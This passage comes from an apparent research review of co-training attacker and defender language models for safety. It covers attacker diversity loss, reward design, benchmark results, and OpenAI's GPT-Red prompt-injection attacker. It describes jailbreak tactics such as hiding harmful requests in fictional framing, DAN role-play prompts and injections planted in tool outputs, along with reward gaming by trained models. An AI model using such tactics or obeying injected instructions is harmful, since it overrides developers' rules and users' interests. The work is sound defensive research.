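Co-training's advantage in preserving the attacker's diversity disappeared when Tava continued all three runs past iteration 12, the original stopping point. At that point, the co-trained attacker still had 89% of its diversity, while the attacker trained against a frozen opponent had lost half. The co-trained attacker's diversity had risen to 1.14 at iteration 7, but it fell steeply in the second half of the run. The other attacker's diversity reached its lowest point, 0.427, at iteration 15 and then stayed around 0.5. When Tava had both attackers write a new set of attacks at iteration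 24, the co-trained attacker's set was the less diverse of the two.

Since the attackers improve at different speeds, Tava also compares them at equal success rates. When between 40% and 50% of attacks succeeded, average ADR was 0.93 with co-training and 0.68 with the frozen defender. When at least 70% succeeded, the averages were 0.55 and 0.51. The co-trained attacker kept most of its variety until it was moderately successful, then lost it as its success rate rose further. Each average in the 40% to 50% range comes from only a few iterations.

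### What one run per arm can show

Each of Tava's arms is a single run, and chance visibly affected the results. The co-trained and frozen arms had identical settings until the first defender update, which comes after iteration 2, but their ADR at iteration 2 differed by 0.16. The frozen arm also had two extremely large attacker updates in the first two iterations, which may have caused it to start narrowing earlier for reasons unrelated to the defender.

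Three earlier runs help estimate the effect of chance. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) co-trained the same pair of models three times, each with a different random seed. At iteration 12, those runs had ADR values of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70. Including the new co-trained run, the average is 0.763, so the new run's 0.891 was unusually high. Measured against this average, freezing the defender lowers diversity by about 0.27 at iteration 12, compared with 0.40 in the single comparison.

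Tava notes that the frozen run lies three standard deviations below the average of the four co-trained runs. This slightly overstates the evidence, because four runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. A t-test that allows for this, and assumes that frozen runs vary as much as co-trained ones, gives a p-value of about 0.08. The delay is probably real, but a second frozen run could change that conclusion.

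The results at the end of training are more reliable. The three older runs finished between 0.60 and 0.64, so all four co-trained attackers lost well over a third of their diversity. The runs also differ much less from one another late in training, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The final gap between the frozen and co-trained arms is about the same size, so the experiment shows no sign of a lasting benefit from the learning defender.

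### Why a reward for success alone narrows the attacks

Tava traces the narrowing to the reward, which depends only on success. Two identical successful attacks receive the same total reward as two different ones. If one style of attack works slightly better than the rest, GRPO makes it more common in the next batch.

For example, over iterations 7 to 12 of Tava's co-trained run, attacks that began with the most common four words succeeded 35% of the time and the others 21%. Suppose half of all attacks use the common opening and all the attacks form one large group. The average reward is then 0.28 and the standard deviation 0.45, so attacks with the common opening have an average advantage of +0.16 and the others −0.16. The update favors the common opening even though about one in five of the other attacks still works.

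If the opening spreads to 90% of the attacks, the average reward is close to the reward for that opening. Its average advantage therefore falls to about +0.03, and that of the other openings falls to −0.27. Training then mostly makes the remaining alternatives less likely. The co-trained run went through much the same two stages. The common opening had a positive average advantage at first, but from iteration 17 its advantage was near zero and that of the alternatives was clearly negative. In the last four iterations, 83% to 88% of the attacks began with the same four words, compared with 80% to 92% in the frozen arm.

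Two other observations support this account. In all 72 attacker updates in the older runs, including the first, successful attacks were more alike than attacks overall. And in all three arms, an attack succeeded about 13 to 14 percentage points more often if the most similar attack from the previous iteration had succeeded. The attacker could therefore raise its reward by staying close to attacks that had worked.

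A learning defender should weaken this incentive by blocking the attacks that have just succeeded. Tava looked for this effect but didn't find it. The benefit of resembling an earlier success was 14.1 points right after a defender update, compared with 12.7 when the defender had not changed. The delay in the co-trained arm therefore has no clear explanation.

Tava also checked several possible technical causes of the fall in diversity. The 512 attacks used for each update were as varied as the full set, so selecting them did not cause the fall. Diversity could also fall without very large updates, since the arm with the halved learning rate made almost none and still lost 30%. Attack length explains part of the fall, because attacks grew longer in training and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Adjusted for length, final diversity was 0.68 for co-training, 0.57 for the frozen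 defender and 0.84 for the halved learning rate.

Tava did not change the reward. The account fits the records, but it rests on associations, some of them weak. In the older runs, a style that was over-represented among the successes did not reliably become more common in the next iteration. An arm that also rewarded the attacker for novelty would be a much better test.

Bullwinkel and colleagues provide some independent support from attackers trained against a frozen GPT-4.1. After 200 steps, their attacker presented almost every request as material for a thriller or crime novel. When they added a bonus for less predictable wording at the start of each attack, the attacker also wrote about documentaries, screenplays and training courses. It still hid each request inside a harmless fictional or professional project, and its success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. A second method, which balances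 the updates to keep the wording from becoming more predictable, barely changed diversity or the success rate. They conclude that the reward has to favor different strategies, because varied wording alone does not produce them.

### Why the two studies end differently

The most obvious difference between Self-RedTeam and Tava is the strength of the learning defender. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's success declined as the defender improved, so an attack that had worked at one point could stop working later. Tava's defender got only about 12 small optimization steps per update. It learned to prefer the refusals in its training pairs, yet 57% to 65% of the attacks on it still succeeded in the last four iterations, about the same as in the frozen arm (51% to 67%). When the same attack keeps succeeding, training does not push the attacker to abandon it. Tava therefore limits the conclusion to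 this training schedule and leaves open what a more heavily trained defender would do.

The attackers also differed in their tasks and training algorithms. Tava's attacker only had to elicit harmful answers, while Self-RedTeam's is rewarded on benign seeds for provoking a refusal, which calls for different tactics. In every iteration, Tava's attacker made 16 attempts at each of the same 96 requests, and GRPO compared the attempts at each request with one another. Self-RedTeam uses REINFORCE++, which handles each prompt once and compares rewards across the whole batch. Repeated practice on a small set of requests may well encourage an attacker to reuse a formula, although neither study tested this.

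Liu and colleagues stopped training at step 200 of a planned 300, so it is unclear whether Self-RedTeam's attacker would have narrowed later. Their diversity curves, averaged over three runs, show no sign of a coming fall, but neither did Tava's co-trained run at iteration 7. A "step" in one study is not equivalent to an "iteration" in the other, so we can't compare the two runs to see whether one merely ended earlier.

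The diversity measures also differ. Liu and colleagues count tactics across attacks on many requests, whereas ADR compares attacks on the same request. An attacker that mostly used one tactic per topic would look varied by the first measure and repetitive by the second. This difference probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement, because Tava also recorded the average distance between attacks on different requests, and the two arms ended close together on that measure too. The distance fell from 0.232 to 0.136 with co-training and to 0.124 with the frozen defender.

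A developer can expect an attacker to become repetitive when its defender is frozen and its reward depends only on success. This happened to Perez and colleagues' question-writer in 2022 and in all three of the later studies. Co-training may delay or reduce the loss of diversity, but a developer can't count on it to prevent that loss. Measuring diversity until the end of the run would be sensible, since a check at iteration 12 would have been badly misleading in Tava's case.

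### Other ways to keep the attacks varied

If the reward causes the narrowing, the direct remedy is to change the reward. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) subtract a penalty when a new attack resembles earlier successful ones in wording or embedding, and they reward the attacker for succeeding against several different models. They report that the attacker stays varied while its success rate against Qwen3-8B, another Alibaba model, rises from 22% to 68%. Their attacker, defender and judge all learn in turn, so this result doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the learning opponents. A developer could also use the same penalty with a frozen defender.

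The attacker's starting point also affects how varied its attacks become. *MAGIC* compares two co-trained attackers that differ only in how they begin. One starts as an ordinary chat model and increasingly concentrates on a few attack mechanisms during training, even though its defender is also learning. The other first learns to imitate example attacks, then develops a broader mix during co-training, including strategies that were rare or absent in the examples.

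*Active Attacks* (2025) describes a method in which the developer regularly trains the defender to resist the attacks found so far and resets the attacker to its original weights. The reset removes the attacker's learned bias toward its earlier tactics, which no longer work against the retrained defender. The developer collects all the attacks and uses them at the end to train the final defender. The defender stays fixed between updates, so the variety of attacks comes from periodically replacing both models. The attacker in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) also trained against a suite of past defender models.

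### Whether the defenders become safer

Liu and colleagues measured their defenders by attack success rate, here the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful response. The fairest comparison is between the two methods when both include supervised fine-tuning, because without it the defenders became much worse at ordinary conversation. The table lists defender-only training first and self-play second. The first four columns use disguised harmful requests, so lower is better. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a set of prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. The last column shows how often the defender complied with harmless requests that look suspicious.

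| Model | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.300 / 0.245 | 0.655 / 0.539 | 0.328 / 0.330 | 0.193 / 0.178 | 0.985 / 0.966 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.202 / 0.179 | 0.566 / 0.489 | 0.214 / 0.222 | 0.159 / 0.161 | 0.992 / 0.979 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.122 / 0.080 | 0.505 / 0.372 | 0.104 / 0.106 | 0.084 / 0.064 | 0.988 / 0.969 |
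| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.102 / 0.094 | 0.259 / 0.214 | 0.230 / 0.239 | 0.137 / 0.144 | 0.941 / 0.936 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 0.251 / 0.138 | 0.432 / 0.240 | 0.452 / 0.396 | 0.260 / 0.221 | 0.894 / 0.806 |

Self-play did better on WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak for all five models. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were 0.080 against 0.122 on WildGuardTest and 0.372 against 0.505 on WildJailbreak. On DAN, self-play made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-14B (0.106 against 0.104), and the only model it helped was the Llama model with its refusals removed. Results on HarmBench were mixed. The clearest gains are on WildJailbreak, whose plain requests supplied the seeds for training. Self-play also made every model refuse harmless requests slightly more often, and in the last row, where the safety gains are largest, compliance with those requests fell by almost nine points.

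Without supervised fine-tuning, self-play's advantage on Qwen2.5-14B was larger and extended to DAN, where its defender had a rate of 0.040, compared with 0.122 for the other defender. But both defenders' win rates fell from about 37% to between 21% and 23% on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a strong reference model. Adding the supervised examples restored the defenders' conversational ability but removed self-play's advantage on DAN.

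Since WildGuard supplied the training rewards, the defenders might have learned to please WildGuard without becoming safer. Liu and colleagues made three checks:

- They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and it did better on 8 of 11 safety metrics than the version trained with WildGuard.
- They attacked the defenders with three automated methods and had other judges score the answers. For Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of one method, PAIR, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, and that of another, X-Teaming, from 76% to 66%.
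- They point to gains on XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench, which by their account use predefined labels and no guard model.

Given these checks, the safety gains are probably real. But the checks compare self-play with the original model or with another version of self-play, so they provide little evidence about whether self-play is better than defender-only training. On the four label-based benchmarks, the two arms with supervised fine-tuning perform nearly equally for Qwen2.5-14B. Three of those benchmarks consist of plain harmful requests, which both defenders already refuse more than 90% of the time, so there is little room for a difference. The fourth, DAN, left more room, but self-play still had no advantage.

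An outside measurement of Self-RedTeam found a similar pattern. Bullwinkel and colleagues reprint the AdvGame paper's figures for a Qwen2.5-7B defender. These figures predate the conference version of Self-RedTeam. Training cut the attack success rate from 85.9% to 41.1% on WildJailbreak, but only from 39.3% to 36.6% on DAN and from 23.7% to 22.0% on WildGuardTest. The last two improvements are far smaller than those Liu and colleagues report for the same base model. The base model's own scores also differ between the two papers, so part of the disagreement must come from how each team ran the tests.

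It is unclear whether more varied attacks make a safer defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that their attacker's heavy use of novels left their defender weak on DAN, where attacks still succeeded about a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues' results are mixed. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacker. On Qwen2.5-14B, with no supervised examples in either version, its defender did slightly better than the one from ordinary self-play on WildGuardTest and HarmBench but worse on WildJailbreak and DAN. On Llama 3.1, the version without reasoning had an attack success rate of only 2.4% on WildJailbreak, but it answered just 52.8% of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. Diversity may help against unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't replace testing the defender.

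The attacker's strength may matter as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues co-trained the same 7-billion-parameter defender with a 7-billion-parameter attacker and, in a separate run, with a 14-billion-parameter one. The defender trained with the larger attacker was safer, with a HarmBench rate of 4.7% compared with 8.1%, but it answered fewer of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak (88.8% compared with 95.6%).

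For defenders, the evidence supports training with a learning attacker over training on a fixed set of plain requests, at least against disguised requests similar to those in training. The added training time is moderate. Liu and colleagues put it at 44% to 48%, mostly because the model has to write attacks during the run. With supervised fine-tuning included, the difference was about 15% for Qwen2.5-7B and vanished for Llama 3.1. Neither study shows that the attacker has to keep learning. A strong attacker, trained beforehand and then frozen, could have rewritten the same seeds into disguised requests for the defender to practise on. Until someone tests this, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the attacker's learning and how much from having an attacker at all.

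## Keeping two learning models stable

When both models learn, an update meant for one role can damage the other. The attacker can find ways to win that don't help the defender improve, or one side can become so strong that the other stops improving. A defender can also forget how to handle attacks it no longer encounters. Developers try to prevent these failures through their choice of weights, rewards, timing and memory.

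### What a defender update does to an attacker with the same weights

Self-RedTeam uses one set of weights for both roles, so every defender update also changes the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues derive the size of this side effect. Let $\theta$ be the shared weights. The defender's gradient $g_D$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the defender's objective (its average reward) fastest, and $g_A$ is the same for the attacker. Each gradient is a list with one number per weight. A defender step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights to

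$$\theta^+ = \theta + \eta\, g_D$$

A small step changes the attacker's objective $J_A$ by the inner product of $g_A$ and the step. To calculate it, multiply each number in one list by its counterpart in the other and add the results. Since the step is $\eta\, g_D$,

$$J_A(\theta^+) = J_A(\theta) + \eta\,\langle g_A, g_D\rangle + O(\eta^2)$$

where $O(\eta^2)$ stands for effects that become negligible at small learning rates. Suppose there are only two weights, with $g_A = (1, -2)$ and $g_D = (-3, 1)$. The inner product is −5, so a defender step with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the attacker's objective by 0.05. If $g_D$ were $(3, 1)$, the inner product would be +1 and the same step would make the attacker slightly better.

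In a zero-sum game, a better defender lowers the attacker's score even if the two share nothing. So the formula isolates the effect of sharing only if $J_A$ is the attacker's score against the pre-step defender.

La Malfa and colleagues argue that the two gradients "collide" because the rewards are opposed, leaving the model mediocre in both roles. When the defender resists an attack, for example, the update makes that attack less likely, so the model learns to avoid prompts it can already handle. But an attacker with its own weights would also learn to avoid attacks that fail. Sharing weights does harm only if the two roles need opposite changes to the same weights, and the derivation doesn't show how often that happens.

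### Separate adapters on a frozen base

To fix this, they freeze the base model and give each role its own adapter, a small set of additional weights. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large matrix of weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 128,000. Each role's gradient now covers only its own adapter, so the inner product of the two gradients is exactly zero. Training the largest version took five hours on three Nvidia H200 processors.

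La Malfa and colleagues compared this method with Self-RedTeam on three sizes of Qwen2.5. Each cell in the table lists the attack success rates for the untrained model, Self-RedTeam and separate adapters, in that order.

| Model | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.282 / 0.234 / 0.122 | 0.949 / 0.885 / 0.721 | 0.677 / 0.603 / 0.320 | 0.241 / 0.156 / 0.088 |
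| 7B | 0.279 / 0.178 / 0.169 | 0.897 / 0.726 / 0.756 | 0.613 / 0.423 / 0.383 | 0.234 / 0.156 / 0.156 |
| 14B | 0.146 / 0.116 / 0.131 | 0.845 / 0.661 / 0.706 | 0.647 / 0.467 / 0.446 | 0.119 / 0.056 / 0.093 |

Separate adapters were much better for the smallest model. At 7 billion weights the results were mixed, and at 14 billion Self-RedTeam did better on three of the four tests.

They also held a tournament in which each method's attacker rewrote 100 harmful requests for the other method's defender. The Self-RedTeam attackers succeeded 6% of the time at both 3 and 7 billion weights, and the adapter attackers 17% and 18%. These rates depend on the defenders as well as the attackers. Against the untrained model, which both attacked, the adapter attackers succeeded 35% and 24% of the time and the Self-RedTeam attackers 18% and 9%, so the adapter attackers were stronger, at least at these two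 sizes.

The comparison both separates the roles and replaces full training with adapters on a frozen base. The frozen base could explain part of the result for the smallest model. Self-RedTeam training lowered that model's average on reasoning tests from 74.5% to 67.1%, while with adapters it fell only to 73.8%. Training one adapter for both roles would show how much the separation contributes. Adapters can also be unstable, and some runs collapsed into producing strings of exclamation marks.

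### How large is the conflict?

*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, measured the conflict directly. It studies attacks that split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. For 250 harmful and 250 benign requests, the team calculated the gradient that each role would have produced in a shared Qwen model with 35 billion weights, and then the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is −1 if the gradients are exactly opposed and 0 if they are unrelated.

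The average cosine between the attacker's and defender's gradients was −0.0083, or −0.010 on harmful requests alone. It was negative in 66% of episodes, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Two checks suggest that the opposed rewards cause this. Pairing the attacker's gradient from one harmful episode with the defender's from another gave an average of +0.001. Removing the rewards and simply making each role's text more likely gave +0.059.

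The two gradients therefore conflict, but only very slightly. A cosine of −0.0083 corresponds to an angle of 90.5 degrees. If the gradients are equally long, the defender's update cancels less than 1% of the improvement from the attacker's own update. With a reward based only on the final verdict, the cosine on harmful requests was −0.057, so the defender's update would cancel about 6%. This figure may be closer to the one for Self-RedTeam, which also scores an exchange once at the end.

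Even these figures may overstate the effect on training, because a trainer averages gradients over a batch before updating. The inner product of the two batch averages combines every attacker gradient with every defender gradient, whether they come from the same episode or different ones. A batch of 64 harmful episodes has 64 matched pairs, averaging −0.010, and 4,032 mismatched pairs, averaging +0.001. If the gradients have similar lengths, the mismatched pairs contribute about six times as much and the conflict disappears. The +0.001 may be a chance result, but a conflict measured within single episodes doesn't establish a conflict between the batch updates.

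The measurement covers one untrained model. The conflict could grow during training or be larger in small models, which would fit the benchmark results. But the measurement doesn't support the strong claim that shared weights leave both roles stuck in a weak compromise.

There are better reasons to use separate models for the attacker and defender. When Llama 3.1 played both roles in Self-RedTeam, it refused to write a quarter of the attacks. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, the AdvGame paper, Paulus and colleagues at Meta argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when suitably prompted is unsafe to use as the defender. With separate weights, a developer can release the defender and keep the attacker private. The defender still depends on the attacker, however, because the attacker writes the prompts it trains on.

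### Rewards that don't pay for gibberish

AdvGame also changes the rewards. The simplest reward for an attacker is the opposite of the defender's, which makes the game zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues object that this makes the attacker's task too easy. Their judge checks whether the defender answers a benign request helpfully or deflects a harmful one with a safe reply on a related subject. Gibberish does neither, so it counts as a failure by the defender. An attacker with the opposite reward can then win by writing prompts that confuse the defender into producing nonsense. The defender learns to resist confusing prompts but gets little practice with persuasive ones.

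Self-RedTeam's rewards are partly vulnerable to the same problem. If its judge labeled nonsense as harmless but not a refusal, a nonsense reply to a harmful request would earn the attacker more than a refusal would. A nonsense reply to a benign request would count as a harmless answer and earn the attacker nothing extra.

AdvGame instead swaps the two goals. It rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one. The attacker succeeds by making one kind of request look like the other. Gibberish is now a bad result for both sides, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

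The judge never gives a score. One round works as follows:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a seed request.
2. The defender writes two replies to each version.
3. For each version, the judge picks the better of the two replies, and the defender learns from that choice.
4. The judge compares the replies to the two versions and picks the version that served the attacker better, and the attacker learns from that choice.
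5. A version that changes the meaning of the seed can't beat one that preserves it.

Paulus and colleagues chose comparisons because language models score replies inconsistently but are better at choosing between two replies. Both models learn from these comparisons through direct preference optimization.

The system greatly reduced attack success for Qwen2.5-7B. The next table gives attack success rates in percent for the full system and for versions with one part changed. The last column gives the score on Arena-Hard, which measures general helpfulness by having a judge model compare answers to difficult questions. Higher Arena-Hard scores are better.

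| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 55.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 52.2 |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| Attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 61.8 |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
| Newest weights write the training texts | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |
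| GRPO on judge scores | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 | 51.5 |

Replacing comparisons with scores more than tripled the attack success rate on WildJailbreak in the final tests, where the judge was GPT-4o, which took no part in training. The version with scores had appeared to do better during training because its own judge also produced the reward curves. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to exploit the scores.

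The defender also resisted attacks that adapt to it. PAIR, in which another model repeatedly revises the attack prompt, succeeded 7.2% of the time, compared with 45.0% against the untrained model. The exception was GCG, which searches for strings of characters that need not be readable. It succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame's defender and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam's. AdvGame's attacker writes natural language, so its defender was not trained against such strings.

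With Llama 3.1, the results were less even. AdvGame reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 6.4%. On DAN, it reduced the rate only from 49.3% to 42.0%, while Self-RedTeam reached 32.3%. AdvGame's defender also answered only 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 98.8%.

### Slow copies

The largest loss in the table came from letting the newest weights write the training texts. In the full system, a slow copy of each model writes the prompts and replies. After every step, the copy moves a little towards the newest weights:

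$$\text{copy} \leftarrow 0.95 \times \text{copy} + 0.05 \times \text{newest weights}$$

This is an exponential moving average. After 14 steps, about half of the copy still comes from weights that predate those steps, so a sudden change in one model reaches the other gradually. (The paper's own formula attaches the 0.95 to the newest weights, but its text calls 0.95 a decay rate, which normally means the share of the old copy that remains.)

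Paulus and colleagues suggest that models trained on their newest outputs may overfit to recent changes. The lag in a slow copy of a model is unlikely to help by itself. In the toy game from the discussion of training schedules, two simultaneous learners spiral away from the equilibrium by about 0.5% a step. If each responds to a slow copy of the other, they spiral out by almost 3% a step, because each is correcting for a position the other has already left. Slow copies probably help language models by smoothing out random variation between updates, and the toy game has no such variation.

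A penalty for drifting from the starting model stabilizes the toy game. If the defender's update becomes $x \leftarrow x + 0.1(y - 0.1x)$, with a matching term for the attacker, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 0.5% a step. AdvGame includes such a penalty for both models. The toy penalty pulls the players towards the equilibrium, but a real one pulls both models towards their starting behavior, so a strong penalty also limits what they can learn.

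AdvGame needs a lot of compute because it uses slow copies and a second full model. Paulus and colleagues used 16 H200 processors, half of them for generating text, for up to 48 hours per run.

### A strong attacker from the start

If the defender is much stronger than the attacker, nearly every attack fails and GRPO gets almost no training signal. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender tends to dominate when both models start untrained, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Their system, AdvGRPO, therefore begins co-training with an attacker that has already trained against a frozen GPT-4.1.

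They tested this choice by removing it in three runs with different random seeds. Average attack success rose from 21.8% to 32.1% on WildJailbreak and from 4.9% to 7.1% on HarmBench. The results on WildJailbreak also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points instead of 5.4. With three runs per version, the rise in the average could be due to chance.

*MAGIC*, by Wen and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, first trains its attacker to imitate thousands of rewritten requests, together with reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker and defender, which have separate weights, then take turns learning. For Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate fell from 70.1% to 19.8% on WildJailbreak and from 36.5% to 2.3% on WildGuardTest.

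The judge that scored those tests, Qwen3Guard, also supplied the training rewards. When GPT-4o judged adaptive attacks, MAGIC's lead over Self-RedTeam was smaller. PAIR succeeded 25.3% of the time against MAGIC's defender and 31.9% of the time against Self-RedTeam's.

Wen and colleagues also trained the defender as usual against an attacker they had frozen after its imitation training. This comes close to the missing test of a capable attacker that stops learning. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-7B. The first column is the success rate on WildJailbreak, the next two show the share of harmless requests the defender answered, and the last is the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

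| Training | Attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak, harmless | XSTest, harmless | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| No attacker, plain requests | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Learning attacker, no imitation stage | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 28.2 |
| Learning attacker, full MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

The defender trained against the frozen attacker resisted more attacks than the fully co-trained defender, but it also refused many more harmless requests and gave worse ordinary answers. Part of its lower attack success rate may come from refusing more often. In this experiment, letting the attacker learn made the defender more useful but raised the attack success rate.

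AdvGame, by contrast, produced a safer defender with a learning attacker than with a fixed one. Attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded 8.5% of the time after training with the learning attacker and 16.6% after training with the fixed one. But the fixed attacker had learned only to produce text in the right format, and a weak frozen attacker gives the defender little practice. MAGIC's frozen attacker had already been trained on 20 ways of disguising a request. Neither experiment froze an attacker after strengthening it with reinforcement learning, so how well such an attacker would train a defender is still unknown.

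### Several rewards at once

AdvGRPO trains both of its models on more than one reward. The attacker gets one reward when the defender's reply is harmful and another for writing a coherent prompt that keeps to the original request. Adding the two rewards before calculating advantages can leave one with little influence. If the attack-success reward has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the prompt-quality reward has one of 0.05, prompt quality has an eighth as much influence as attack success. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore calculate a separate advantage for each reward, combine them with chosen weights and rescale the result.

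With the raw rewards added instead, average attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 30.4%. The standard deviation across seeds was 14.9 points, so the clearest effect was again less reliable training.

Preventing some failures also required fixed rules. In longer attacks, the attacker often answered the harmful request itself instead of getting the defender to do so. Its prompt reward is therefore zero if the text contains formatting typical of an answer, such as code blocks or numbered lists. The defender could mislead the judge by switching languages, so it gets no reward if its reply to an English request exceeds a threshold of 30% non-Latin letters.

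### How long each turn should last

AdvGRPO's attacker and defender take turns training for ten steps each. Longer turns give each model a steadier target but also more time to specialize against one version of its opponent. Very long turns made the players in the toy game jump between extremes, but a turn of ten small updates is far shorter.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared ten-step turns with single-step turns, again using three seeds for each:

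| Turn length | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |
| One step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 1.9 ± 0.5 |

The paper counts longer turns among the parts that improve safety, but every difference is within about one standard deviation, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer ten steps to one. The label for the second version, "w/o Alternating", is misleading because the models still take turns. The experiment therefore doesn't compare alternating with simultaneous updates.

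AdvGame updates both models in every round and performs well, so training them in turns isn't essential. Paulus and colleagues reported that GRPO was unstable in AdvGame, whereas none of Bullwinkel and colleagues' versions broke down in training. The judge may explain some of AdvGame's trouble with GRPO, because AdvGame's preference-based version also did much worse when the judge gave scores. Its HarmBench rate was then 14.1%, close to the GRPO version's 14.9%.

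### Choosing the checkpoint

The best checkpoint of a co-trained defender may come before the end of training. Bullwinkel and colleagues track the attacker's reward for harmful replies and choose the defender checkpoint from when this reward levels off. They argue that after this point neither side is improving, and the defender risks overfitting to the few tactics the attacker still uses. In their main runs, the rewards fluctuated for about 500 steps before settling.

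The rule takes little extra work because it uses numbers that the trainer already records, but it depends on interpreting a flat reward curve correctly. The reward can level off because the defender has become robust, because the attacker has stopped exploring, or because both are changing at the same rate. If the attacker has narrowed to one kind of story, a flat curve shows only that the defender has stopped improving against that kind of story. Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender, which remained weak on DAN, may be an example.

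### Remembering earlier attackers

A defender that trains only against the newest attacker can lose its resistance to older tactics. The simplest protection is to keep past attacks and replay them, as *DACE* does. Stored attacks take up almost no space and need no second model to generate them, but they can't adapt to the defender's replies. This matters mainly for attacks that develop over several turns, and little for single prompts. An attack that beat an early defender may also be too easy for a later one.

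Keeping the attackers themselves solves the first problem, because an old checkpoint can write new prompts and react to the current defender. *CoER* (2026), a co-training method for defending AI agents against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, includes a population of old attackers in its training. The pool can also consist of defenders, as in *GPT-Red*.

Adapters greatly reduce the memory needed for a pool of attackers. In La Malfa and colleagues' largest model, the two adapters together add about 250 million weights, or 1.8% of the base. Twenty such pairs would take about a third of the space of one full copy, and all could run on the same frozen base. Training time is the larger burden, because each episode against an old attacker replaces one against the current attacker.

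The case for training against a pool of saved attackers rests more on game theory and game-playing systems than on experiments with language models. A useful test would be to train two defenders for the same number of episodes, one against the newest attacker and the other against a mixture of old and new attackers, and then evaluate both against every saved attacker.

### The choices compared

The figures in this table are attack success rates on WildJailbreak, with the recommended choice first.

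| Choice | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights or adapters | Updates for one role change the other | Clear gains at 3B, mixed at 7B and 14B; very small measured conflict | A second full model, or adapters of 1–3% |
| Swapped goals instead of opposite rewards | Attacker wins by causing gibberish | Mainly a theoretical argument | Every seed needs a harmful or benign label |
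| Comparing replies instead of scoring them | Models exploit inconsistent scores | 8.5% against 30.8% | At least two replies per prompt |
| Slow copies that write the training texts | Overfitting to recent changes | 8.5% against 49.5% | Memory for a copy of each model |
| Training the attacker first | Defender dominates and the attacker stops learning | 21.8% against 32.1%, with wide variation between seeds | An extra training stage |
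| A separate advantage for each reward | One goal drowns out another | 21.8% against 30.4%, with wide variation between seeds | Almost none |
| Ten-step turns | Unsteady targets | 21.8% against 22.9% for single steps, within chance | Each model is idle half the time |
| Stopping when the attacker's reward levels off | Overfitting to a narrow attacker | A reasoned rule, without a controlled comparison | Almost none, but a flat curve can mislead |
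| Replaying old attacks or keeping old attackers | Forgetting earlier tactics | Strong in games, thin for language models | Storage and fewer episodes against the newest attacker |

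## How OpenAI used both methods in GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, one of its 2026 production models, on attacks from GPT-Red, a model that had already finished learning to attack. OpenAI described the work in July 2026 in a research paper, *GPT-Red*, and a shorter *GPT-Red* announcement. GPT-Red had trained against a group of defenders, using about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. GPT-5.6 therefore faced a strong, frozen attacker, an arrangement that the MAGIC and AdvGame experiments did not test. But OpenAI published no matching run in which the attacker kept learning.

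### What the attacker can change

GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections, texts meant to make a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. In a direct injection, a user tries to override the rules set by an application's developer. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in material an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email, web page or file.

Real attackers control very little of what an agent sees, so OpenAI lets GPT-Red edit only one tool response (such as the text a search returns) or a few ordinary files. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text where the attack will go.

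It can also test drafts on the defender and see how the defender behaves. To measure how much this helps, OpenAI had a frozen attacker make either independent attempts or sequential ones, where it could learn from earlier results within the episode. With the same number of queries, the sequential attacker succeeded more often, especially when that number was large.

### One round of training

The *GPT-Red* paper sets out a loop of seven steps:

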